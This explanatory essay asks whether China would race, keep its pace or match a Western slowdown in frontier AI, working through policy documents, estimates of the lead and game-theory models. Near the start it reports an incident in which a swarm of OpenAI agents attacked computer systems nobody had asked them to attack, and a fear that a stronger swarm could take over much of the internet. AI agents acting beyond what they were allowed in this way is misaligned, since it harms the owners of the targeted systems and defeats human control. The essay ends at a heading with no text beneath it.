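# Whether China would race ahead or hold back if the West slowed AI

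## What does the claim that China would take the lead assume?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, most of them American, do that work. Since 2023, some researchers and executives have asked them to slow down so that safety research can keep up. A common objection is that if American and allied companies or governments deliberately slowed this work (a Western slowdown), Chinese developers would carry on and take the lead.

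The claim that China would take the lead is a forecast about how China would behave, and evidence can bear on it. In September 2026, senior American officials used it to argue against a proposal from inside the AI industry.

### The proposal and the reply

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he thought could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face,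 which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He hoped this would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to do this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

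That last step is mostly about China, and Amodei wanted both pressure and talks. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that American companies should not slow down while Chinese laboratories remained free to advance. He backed limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, and protection against model theft. He thought a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. Talks could begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later lead to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thought a full global pause was unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify. China's foreign ministry called this kind of talk fearmongering.

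President Donald Trump answered the next day, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on television that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the argument before the essay appeared. He said at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). By early October he had softened a little. He still criticised "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

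Johnson opposes a moratorium on AI because he says it would give China an edge, but he accepts voluntary slowdowns. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes him as saying of companies that want to slow down, "If they want to slow it down, they should." David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, told the companies much the same. But if Chinese developers keep going, a voluntary slowdown reduces the United States' lead as much as a compulsory one of the same size. Johnson and Sacks may expect a voluntary slowdown to be short, or easy to reverse. Otherwise, they object to government control for reasons other than China.

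Amodei accepts most of the claim. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if they survived those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. So Amodei and the White House disagree largely about how much slower the United States can go given its lead.

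### Four premises about China

Johnson's prediction assumes that China's leaders or companies would want the lead in frontier AI, and not merely cheap models that work well in factories and phones. It also assumes that they would have the chips, electricity and engineers to take the lead, and methods that still work without a stronger American model to learn from. For the prediction to hold, neither China's rules nor its leaders' fears about AI could hold its developers back, and China could not respond to the West's slowdown by slowing down too.

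None of these premises is obvious, including the one about fear. In the same week as the quarrel in Washington, Mint reported that China's internet regulator had issued an updated safety framework, with a warning to watch for AI progress that escapes human control. It also reported that senior executives in China's AI industry had generally not called for slower development. A government can worry about a technology and still push it forward, as the American government has often done.

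The claim also depends on some premises more than others. If China's leaders had no wish to reach the frontier first, they would have no motive to sprint, but Chinese companies that kept to their existing plans could still pass a rival that had stopped. Showing that China is not racing therefore doesn't refute the claim. Stronger replies would be that China lacks the means to go beyond the present frontier, that something at home holds it back, or that it would match a Western slowdown.

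The claim also assumes that the slowdown would use up the West's whole lead. According to Bauschard's account of Amodei's essay, democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold, and slowing any further would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody has said what the lead would be in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI at work in vehicles, hospitals and government offices. He argues that the lead that matters is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor repair. Military power also requires factories, minerals and trained people, not just a lead at the frontier. These points weaken the step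 from "China leads" to "China dominates", but not the forecast that China would lead, since Chinese models could become the most capable in the world even if China did not dominate.

### Four ways China could respond

Commentators often speak as if China must either race or cooperate. There are at least four possibilities:

- Racing: China speeds up in order to reach or pass the frontier first, for instance by moving money, chips and staff into frontier training because it sees an opening.
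- Continuing at its own pace: Chinese companies and ministries carry on with existing plans, whatever American companies do.
- Quietly slowing: regulators or companies in China hold models back because the other side has slowed, without announcing it or signing anything.
- Formally matching: China accepts stated limits in an agreement, in return for limits on the other side.

An unannounced slowdown is the hardest kind to recognise from outside, because a laboratory that releases its next model late may be holding back or may be short of chips.

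The claim depends heavily on how Chinese developers would respond to a Western slowdown. Let L be the American lead in months, meaning that the best Chinese models today equal the best American models of L months ago. Let w and c be the pace of Western and Chinese developers during the slowdown, each as a fraction of the frontier's previous speed. The lead then shrinks by c − w months every month, and if c is larger than w, Chinese developers catch up after L / (c − w) months.

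The table works this through for a lead of six months. Both the lead and the Chinese paces are invented for illustration.

| Chinese response | Assumed Chinese pace | Time to draw level, West at half pace | Time to draw level, West stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 1.5 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Continuing at its own pace | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Quietly slowing, in part | 0.75 | 24 months | 8 months |
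| Formally matching | same as the West | never | never |

China would overtake the United States sooner by racing, but it could also do so by continuing at its current pace if the Western slowdown lasted long enough. The American lead would survive six months of the West at half pace if China continued as it was, but not if China raced. After two years at half pace, the lead would be gone in either case, and would have survived only if China had slowed to match the West. Anyone answering the claim therefore has to specify how long the slowdown would last and how deep it would be.

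The formula leaves out at least two things. The first is that Chinese progress may depend partly on American progress. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common. If distillation matters a good deal, slower American progress gives Chinese developers less to learn from, so c falls along with w and the crossing comes later or not at all. The second is recursive self-improvement, which could have the opposite effect. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a country that edges ahead might keep pulling away, making even a brief Chinese lead hard to reverse.

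### How large is the lead?

The arithmetic requires a lead measured in months, which the available figures do not give. The most general figure is a 2.7 per cent overall performance gap between the top American and Chinese models, from the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Qi (2026) reports it in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making the gap look small. Qi adds that leading models from the two countries have traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025.

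How small a gap of 2.7 per cent is depends on the measure used. The 2025 edition of the index took its comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These votes measure which answers people prefer. They can miss large differences on long or difficult tasks that few visitors set, and they don't show how many months one country is ahead of the other. The index comes out in spring, so its 2026 figure predates the models that both countries released over the summer.

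The bank JPMorgan, which Qi also quotes, judged that the summer's Chinese releases, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier at a much lower price, though the United States still led in capability. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Analysts often measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. This gap overstates China's lag if a Chinese company keeps a better model to itself or sells it only as a service, even though Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

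Tests of hacking skill are limited in a different way, because they measure only how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. That matters a great deal for security, but a country's developers can be far behind in hacking and close in other skills. Neither kind of lag shows how far behind China is in AI overall.

People who follow the field closely disagree about how far behind China is. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger the Western lead, and points to revenues, benchmark scores and an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, describes Chinese efforts as trailing closely and argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Its estimate is not neutral, because Anthropic competes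 with the Chinese companies and wants those controls.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, would like a slowdown that gives an extra year or two. If democracies can slow only by the size of their lead, they need a lead that long, which Anthropic says tighter controls might produce. On the company's own account, then, democracies cannot yet slow down as much as Amodei hopes and stay ahead unless China also shows some restraint. This may be why he wants both the controls and the talks. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and that Trump shares the aim of keeping China from catching up.

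### Who is "China", and who is "the West"?

Party and state bodies, local governments and companies share the decisions that determine how fast AI develops in China. The Politburo, some two dozen senior Communist Party officials under Xi Jinping, sets the general direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into national plans, and its ministries and commissions handle investment, industrial policy and research funding. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, answers to both the Party leadership and the state, and controls which AI services may open to the public. Local governments compete for AI companies with subsidies, land and cheap computing power. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI choose most of what they train and when they release it.

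The four responses require different things of these bodies. Formal matching needs a decision by China's top leaders and a regulator able to enforce it. A national sprint would probably need the top leaders too, at least to direct scarce chips to a few developers. Continuing at its own pace needs no new decision, so it is the natural default, and China could take the lead without anyone deciding to pursue it.

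"The West" here mainly means the large American AI laboratories. Alberto names Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, as the two companies that dominate the frontier. The other executives whom The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* lists as backing or agreeing with Amodei run xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. European governments matter for market rules and the supply of chipmaking machines, but they showed little interest in a slowdown. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that they ruled out halting AI within days of the essay. If the large American laboratories slowed together, the frontier would slow whatever Europe did, while a slowdown in Europe alone would hardly change its pace.

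## Would it be in China's interest to match a slowdown?

If China carried on while the West slowed down, it might take the lead, but it might also cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of a very capable system. Outsiders can't be sure how likely Beijing thinks that is. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can at least show how likely a catastrophe would have to be before matching the slowdown became China's better choice.

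### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think stopping is too risky for either side usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. If the AI race works like this, China would keep going whatever the West did, either to take the lead or to avoid falling behind. An agreement to slow down would not last, since each side would gain by breaking it.

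In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and each can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone catches nothing. If both hunt the stag, or both hunt rabbits, neither can do better by changing only their own choice, so the game has two Nash equilibria. The hunters have no reason to cheat each other, but each needs to be confident that the other will join the hunt for the stag.

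In both games, China would carry on (either racing or continuing at its own pace) if it expected the West to carry on. The games differ in what China would prefer if it were sure the West was holding back.

### A worked example

Suppose the West holds back. On an illustrative scale, China gets 70 if it also holds back, 100 if it carries on and takes the lead safely, and 0 if carrying on ends in a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, carrying on is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 70 only if p is above 30 per cent. China's leaders therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if they think the risk is below 30 per cent, and a stag hunt if they think it is higher.

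China might also carry on and fail to take the lead, for instance because it was short of chips. The less likely it is to take the lead, the lower the risk of catastrophe at which matching becomes the better choice. Suppose it had a 60 per cent chance of the lead and would otherwise draw level with the West, which is worth 70. Without a catastrophe, carrying on is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88. Matching is better once 88 × (1 − p) falls below 70, which means p above about 20 per cent.

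Other changes to the example move the threshold too:

| Illustrative assumption | Matching pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| China is sure to take the lead if it carries on | 30% |
| China has a 60% chance of the lead, otherwise parity | about 20% |
| First row, but a catastrophe counts as −100 | 15% |
| First row, but a 5% risk remains even if both slow down | 33.5% |
| First row, but matching is worth only 50 | 50% |

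The last row may be the most realistic, because matching would leave China in second place for as long as the slowdown lasted. A government that valued matching at only 50 for this reason would not slow down even if it put the chance of catastrophe at nearly 50%. Offering China something in return, such as easier access to chips, would make matching worth more to it.

The danger also depends on whether China sprints or keeps its current pace. A developer that sprinted would probably have to skip safety work, whereas one that kept its pace while its main rival slowed might feel it could take its time. Beijing could therefore consider a sprint too dangerous and still see no reason to slow down.

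### If the West does not hold back

For the case where the West carries on, suppose that China gets 30 if the West takes the lead, and that if both carry on, each has an even chance of leading, which is worth 65 to China on average. A catastrophe harms everyone, so China faces the danger even if it stays out of the race. The table gives China's average result for a low and a high estimate of p.

| | West holds back, p = 10% | West carries on, p = 10% | West holds back, p = 40% | West carries on, p = 40% |
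|---|---|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 70 | 27 | 70 | 18 |
| China carries on | 90 | 58.5 | 60 | 39 |

If the West carries on, China does better by carrying on too, at either level of danger. If it held back alone, it would give up its chance of the lead and still be exposed to a Western accident. A second racer might make an accident more likely, but at the higher estimate of 40 per cent, China would do better to hold back only if its joining the race raised the danger above 72 per cent.

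If the West's payoffs are the same as China's and the danger is 10 per cent, mutual racing is the only stable outcome. At 40 per cent, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. China would then have to be at least 68 per cent sure that the West was holding back for matching to be the better choice. If the danger were 60 per cent, it would need to be only 32 per cent sure.

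The assumption that a catastrophe harms everyone matters here. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a similar game between a player who is always safe and one who is always unsafe. Only mutual unsafe development is stable when the maximum risk is below about 52 per cent, and both outcomes are stable from there to about 92 per cent. Above that, only mutual safety is stable, because a disaster in that game wipes out only the unsafe player's winnings. Losing control of a very powerful AI system would harm the safe player too.

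The example also assumes that the West would keep holding back even as China pulled ahead. If the West were certain to notice in time and resume, China would be choosing between 70 from matching and at most 65 from a two-sided race, so matching would pay even if AI were perfectly safe. If the chance of that were only 50 per cent, the threshold would fall from 30 per cent to about 15. China therefore has more reason to match a slowdown if the West can reverse it.

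### What the published models find

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the general rule behind the 30 per cent. Let W be how much better winning is than both sides holding back, and D how much worse a catastrophe is than both holding back. Mutual restraint becomes a stable outcome once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), which is 30 per cent in the worked example, where W is 30 and D is 70. The post's author thinks catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, which would lower the threshold to 10 per cent or less. The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose the race, which people who favour racing mostly talk about, but that does affect how sure each side must be that the other will hold back. If the probability of catastrophe were 40 per cent, China would need to be 68 per cent sure of Western restraint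 if it got 30 when the West led, and 73 per cent sure if it got 10.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar rule in a different way in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, and assume that exactly one of two countries will build it. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. With illustrative values of 100 for A,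 40 for B and 0.3 for x, the game becomes a stag hunt when c exceeds 12.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding to the model dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

In Abraham and colleagues' stag hunt model, restraint means that neither country accelerates, but neither slows down. The model therefore supports the view that China might not accelerate if America did not, which is weaker than the view that China would match a slowdown.

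*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model closer to the question. Two states, one of them ahead, each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Racing adds speed but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Four situations are possible, depending on the size of the gap and how bad a catastrophe would be. In the first, both states pause. In the second, both race. In the third, either of those outcomes is stable, as in the stag hunt. In the fourth, called "Subversion", the front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and has a high chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

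Subversion is close to the claim that China would take the lead, except that racing gives the state behind only a chance of doing so. It arises because the state behind is harder to restrain. In a winner-takes-all race with little doubt about the technology, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that two evenly matched states would each match the other's pause if they thought a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state far behind, the figure rises towards 4.2, because it would almost certainly lose if both paused and so gives up little by gambling. This casts doubt on Amodei's hope that a wider American lead would make a deal with China easier, since in this model a wider lead gives China less reason to join one.

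In the same model, the laggard's threshold for slowing down falls if winning is worth less or if nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built. But each side chooses only once, so the model doesn't account for a long slowdown using up the lead.

### The prize, the danger and the security dilemma

These models treat the value of winning and the danger as separate numbers, but Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two rise together. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, as advocates of a race assume, then it could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. A rival that believed in the advantage would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home.

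Katzke and Futerman describe that last danger as a threat to American democracy, but it should also worry the Chinese Communist Party, which allows no rival centre of power. The threat of attack is less certain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine a nuclear state going to war over what would look like harmless research, but they think war more likely if one side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed.

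Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a side that holds back alone gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will, so they think an agreement could work with far from perfect checks. But the threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint at five times winning alone, and a government that cared more about winning would want far better checks. They also accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, in order to argue that it is a reason not to race. If the advantage would be smaller, winning and losing control both matter less, and their argument does not establish whether the race would still be a stag hunt.

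Even two governments that preferred restraint could end up racing because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. What one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, and the second state's response then confirms the first state's fears. A Western slowdown could start this cycle if it came with tighter limits on chip sales, as Amodei proposes. Beijing might see the two together as a plan to keep China permanently behind, and Chinese efforts to escape the limits would then look to Washington like an attempt to race ahead.

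AI makes the problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. They doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence but think it could feel compelled to if America insisted that a race was under way. Their argument is about motives and history and doesn't use a formal model.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to go faster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that, in this model, a team that loses to a safe rival keeps a share of the benefit, which shrinks as enmity between the teams grows. More teams and more enmity both raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the risk rises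 as teams learn more about each other, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that cutting corners on safety might win the race. An agreement would therefore need to show each side that the other was keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about how close the other was to building powerful AI.

### Companies and early profits

A game between two states leaves out the companies that build the models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI would still be competing during an American slowdown, and each would have reason to use it to get ahead of the other two. The Chinese government might see a stag hunt while its companies were still in a prisoner's dilemma, in which case it would have to restrain them to match the slowdown. America has competition at home too. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model ignores such "nested games" and give the example of American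 parties that plan around the next election, which could lead them to make choices that are worse for the country in the long run. A Chinese leader who expected a new president to drop the slowdown would have less reason to match it.

Countries also benefit from AI before anyone reaches AGI, because better models bring in customers every year and governments can use them at once. Abraham and colleagues account for this in a second version of their game, in which each country earns something every round until AGI appears. With the illustrative values above and c set at 20, high enough for a stag hunt, suppose AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Mutual restraint then holds unless a country that accelerates alone earns at least 8 points more per round than it would under restraint. If the chance is 10 per cent, an extra 0.9 of a point is enough to end mutual restraint. So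 the further off AGI seems, the more the decision depends on ordinary profits rather than fear of a catastrophe.

Repeated interaction can also help, because each side can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. When AGI is distant, that threat works only if both sides would earn more in the meantime by holding back than by racing. They might, if accidents put customers off or the extra spending was wasted. But if faster development makes better products, the threat does little to deter either side. Each side must also be able to see when the other has sped up.

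### Whose estimate of the danger?

The RAND model assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the danger. In reality the two governments may disagree, and the lower estimate can decide the result. Suppose Washington puts p at 40 per cent and Beijing puts it at 10. On the figures in the worked example, Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but Beijing would carry on regardless, so Washington's best reply is to carry on too. Even if both put p at 40 per cent, restraint can fail if Beijing thinks Washington puts it at 10. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" gives Beijing little reason to think he is frightened of the danger.

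Frightened leaders may still go ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues would like countries to share what they learn about AI safety, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make a Chinese lead less dangerous for everyone. It would also lower p in Beijing's calculation and so weaken China's reason to match a slowdown, unless safety work made restraint more attractive in some other way.

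No model can show how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but they cite American opinion polls and mostly Western government action. Surveys of AI researchers can suggest how large the danger is, but not what the Politburo believes, and public warnings from Chinese leaders are only indirect evidence of its beliefs.

How much China values winning is just as uncertain. Abraham and colleagues note that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models first. If so, the country that came second would lose less. If B rises from 40 to 80 in their formula, the danger needed to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt falls from 12 to 4. But if China cared little about being first, it might also ignore a Western slowdown and continue at its own pace.

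## Is China trying to build AGI first?

Outsiders cannot see how much China's leaders value building AGI first, but they can read what the government plans to fund and measure, and watch what Chinese companies do. The government and the companies seem to want different things. The heads of several companies say they want to build AGI, while the government's plans barely mention it and focus on getting AI used throughout the economy.

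### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. People who believe that China is racing often quote its goal for 2030, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center" (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). The plan also sets goals for two earlier dates, and each date has targets for the size of the industry.

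| Date | Goal for China's AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and uses lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and uses lead the world | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

China could reach the industry targets by selling enough cameras, robots and software, without training the world's best model. The State Council did want China to lead, but across a whole field of science and industry, and it set no date for AGI. It wrote of building a "first-mover advantage", described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted it to strengthen national defence. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

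### Xi's study session and "AI Plus"

Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, when Chinese companies had already built strong language models. According to the official summary, he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and for AI development focused on applications. He also invoked the "new whole-nation system", the Party's name for directing money, companies and research institutes at a national goal, but he did not name AGI as that goal.

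That August the State Council issued guidelines called "AI Plus", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus health care. Their main targets are for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, which is meant to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines don't define how officials should measure adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares several surveys. In one from July 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. A measure like the July 2024 survey's would put China past 70 per cent before the target was set, but one like Microsoft's would put it far below.

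Adoption targets encourage officials to put AI into factories and clinics but give them no particular reason to fund a frontier training run.

### Half a sentence on general AI

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides government policy from 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the new plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

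China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI in half a sentence. EUCLERA's translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, lists technologies to encourage, such as AI agents and robots, and then adds "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The translator seems to have added "actively", since the Chinese sentence quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, has no such word.

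Translators also disagree about what the government wants to explore. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI in the American sense or just "general-purpose" AI, which is useful for many tasks but need not match people at most of them. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers the second translation. The Politburo used the term in April 2023, when it told officials to pay attention to this kind of AI. The term is also part of the Chinese name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory that aims to build something like a human mind. The plan's drafters probably knew of the stronger meaning and may have found the ambiguity convenient.

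The plan goes into much more detail about everyday uses, with a separate box on AI in science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The government promises cheaper computing for small companies, shared data for sectors such as energy and health care, and AI tutors and medical assistants. It will also study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which could train frontier models but could equally serve millions of ordinary users. The government's 2026 work report, which covers only that year, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal, to be explored while other kinds of AI deliver practical benefits.

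Beijing still sees itself as competing with other countries in AI. Chorzempa finds striking similarities between the plan and America's 2025 AI Action Plan. Both aim to speed up the development and spread of AI, and the Chinese plan refers to winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. In the United States, too, the drive towards AGI comes mainly from companies, so the near-absence of AGI from Chinese state plans is weaker evidence of a difference between the two countries than it first appears.

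### What the companies want and what they spend

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He thought it might take two, five or ten years, but expected it within people's lifetimes. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI now looked certain and would be only a step towards the eventual goal of superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. The last stage is recursive self-improvement, the development that frightens Amodei most, and one of China's largest technology companies now publicly aims for it.

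Wu also sells cloud computing, which superintelligence would need a lot of. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) treats him and Liang as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than the American one does. Other Chinese developers have more ordinary businesses. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) gets over 60 per cent of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own computers, and that MiniMax gets about 70 per cent from selling access to its models abroad. But a company can sell ordinary products to fund more ambitious research, as OpenAI does, so its sales are weak evidence of its aims.

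The difference in spending is easier to measure. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave figures to a US House committee in April. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's yearly rate. Tom's Hardware later put their planned total for 2026 at about $725 billion.

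These sums overstate what companies spend on trying to reach AGI, because they include data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers. Still, they show that no Chinese company is building at the American scale. Wu said that Alibaba would spend more than planned, but even twice the planned amount would leave it far behind the American companies.

Chinese companies also have less to spend. According to CSIS, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than the carmaker Tesla. American export controls also limit which chips they can buy. Chan himself blames the shortage of computing power on those controls and on limited capital. The gap in spending is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese companies want, since a company that couldn't get more chips might spend about the same whether or not it wanted to build AGI.

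### The case that China is not racing

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI but want AI to "turbocharge" a wide range of industries and services. In his view, Chinese developers compete mainly by getting more out of each chip, giving models away so that developers around the world build on them, and putting AI into machines such as cars and robots. The state supports the last of these with both plans and money, and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical machine) is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

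Other specialists hold similar views. According to CSIS, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu argue that AGI has distracted American technology companies while China concentrates on near-term uses of AI. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the Asia Society, thinks the new five-year plan focuses more on security than the last one. But in the DigiChina forum, he describes its aims as control over critical technologies and rapid deployment at scale, with AGI only something to "explore".

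Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close or that current methods would be enough to reach it. They also found it unclear whether China's top leaders wanted AGI. The advisers' doubts may have faded since, because the models of 2026 are much more capable than those the advisers had seen.

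The idea that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI comes in good part from Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for a Chinese race "threadbare". Weak evidence in 2024 doesn't rule out a race then or later.

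Beijing's handling of imported chips is better evidence, because China had to give something up. When Washington relaxed its controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing restricted purchases to protect its own chipmakers. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, wrote in the spring of 2026 that none seemed to have been sold there yet, judging by remarks from the American commerce secretary. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought that whoever got it first would win, would surely have let its laboratories buy all the H200s they could. Beijing preferred to build up an industry that foreigners couldn't cut off. That choice makes sense in a contest lasting decades, so it is evidence against a sprint to AGI, though China may still want to lead eventually.

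### The case for judging China by its conduct

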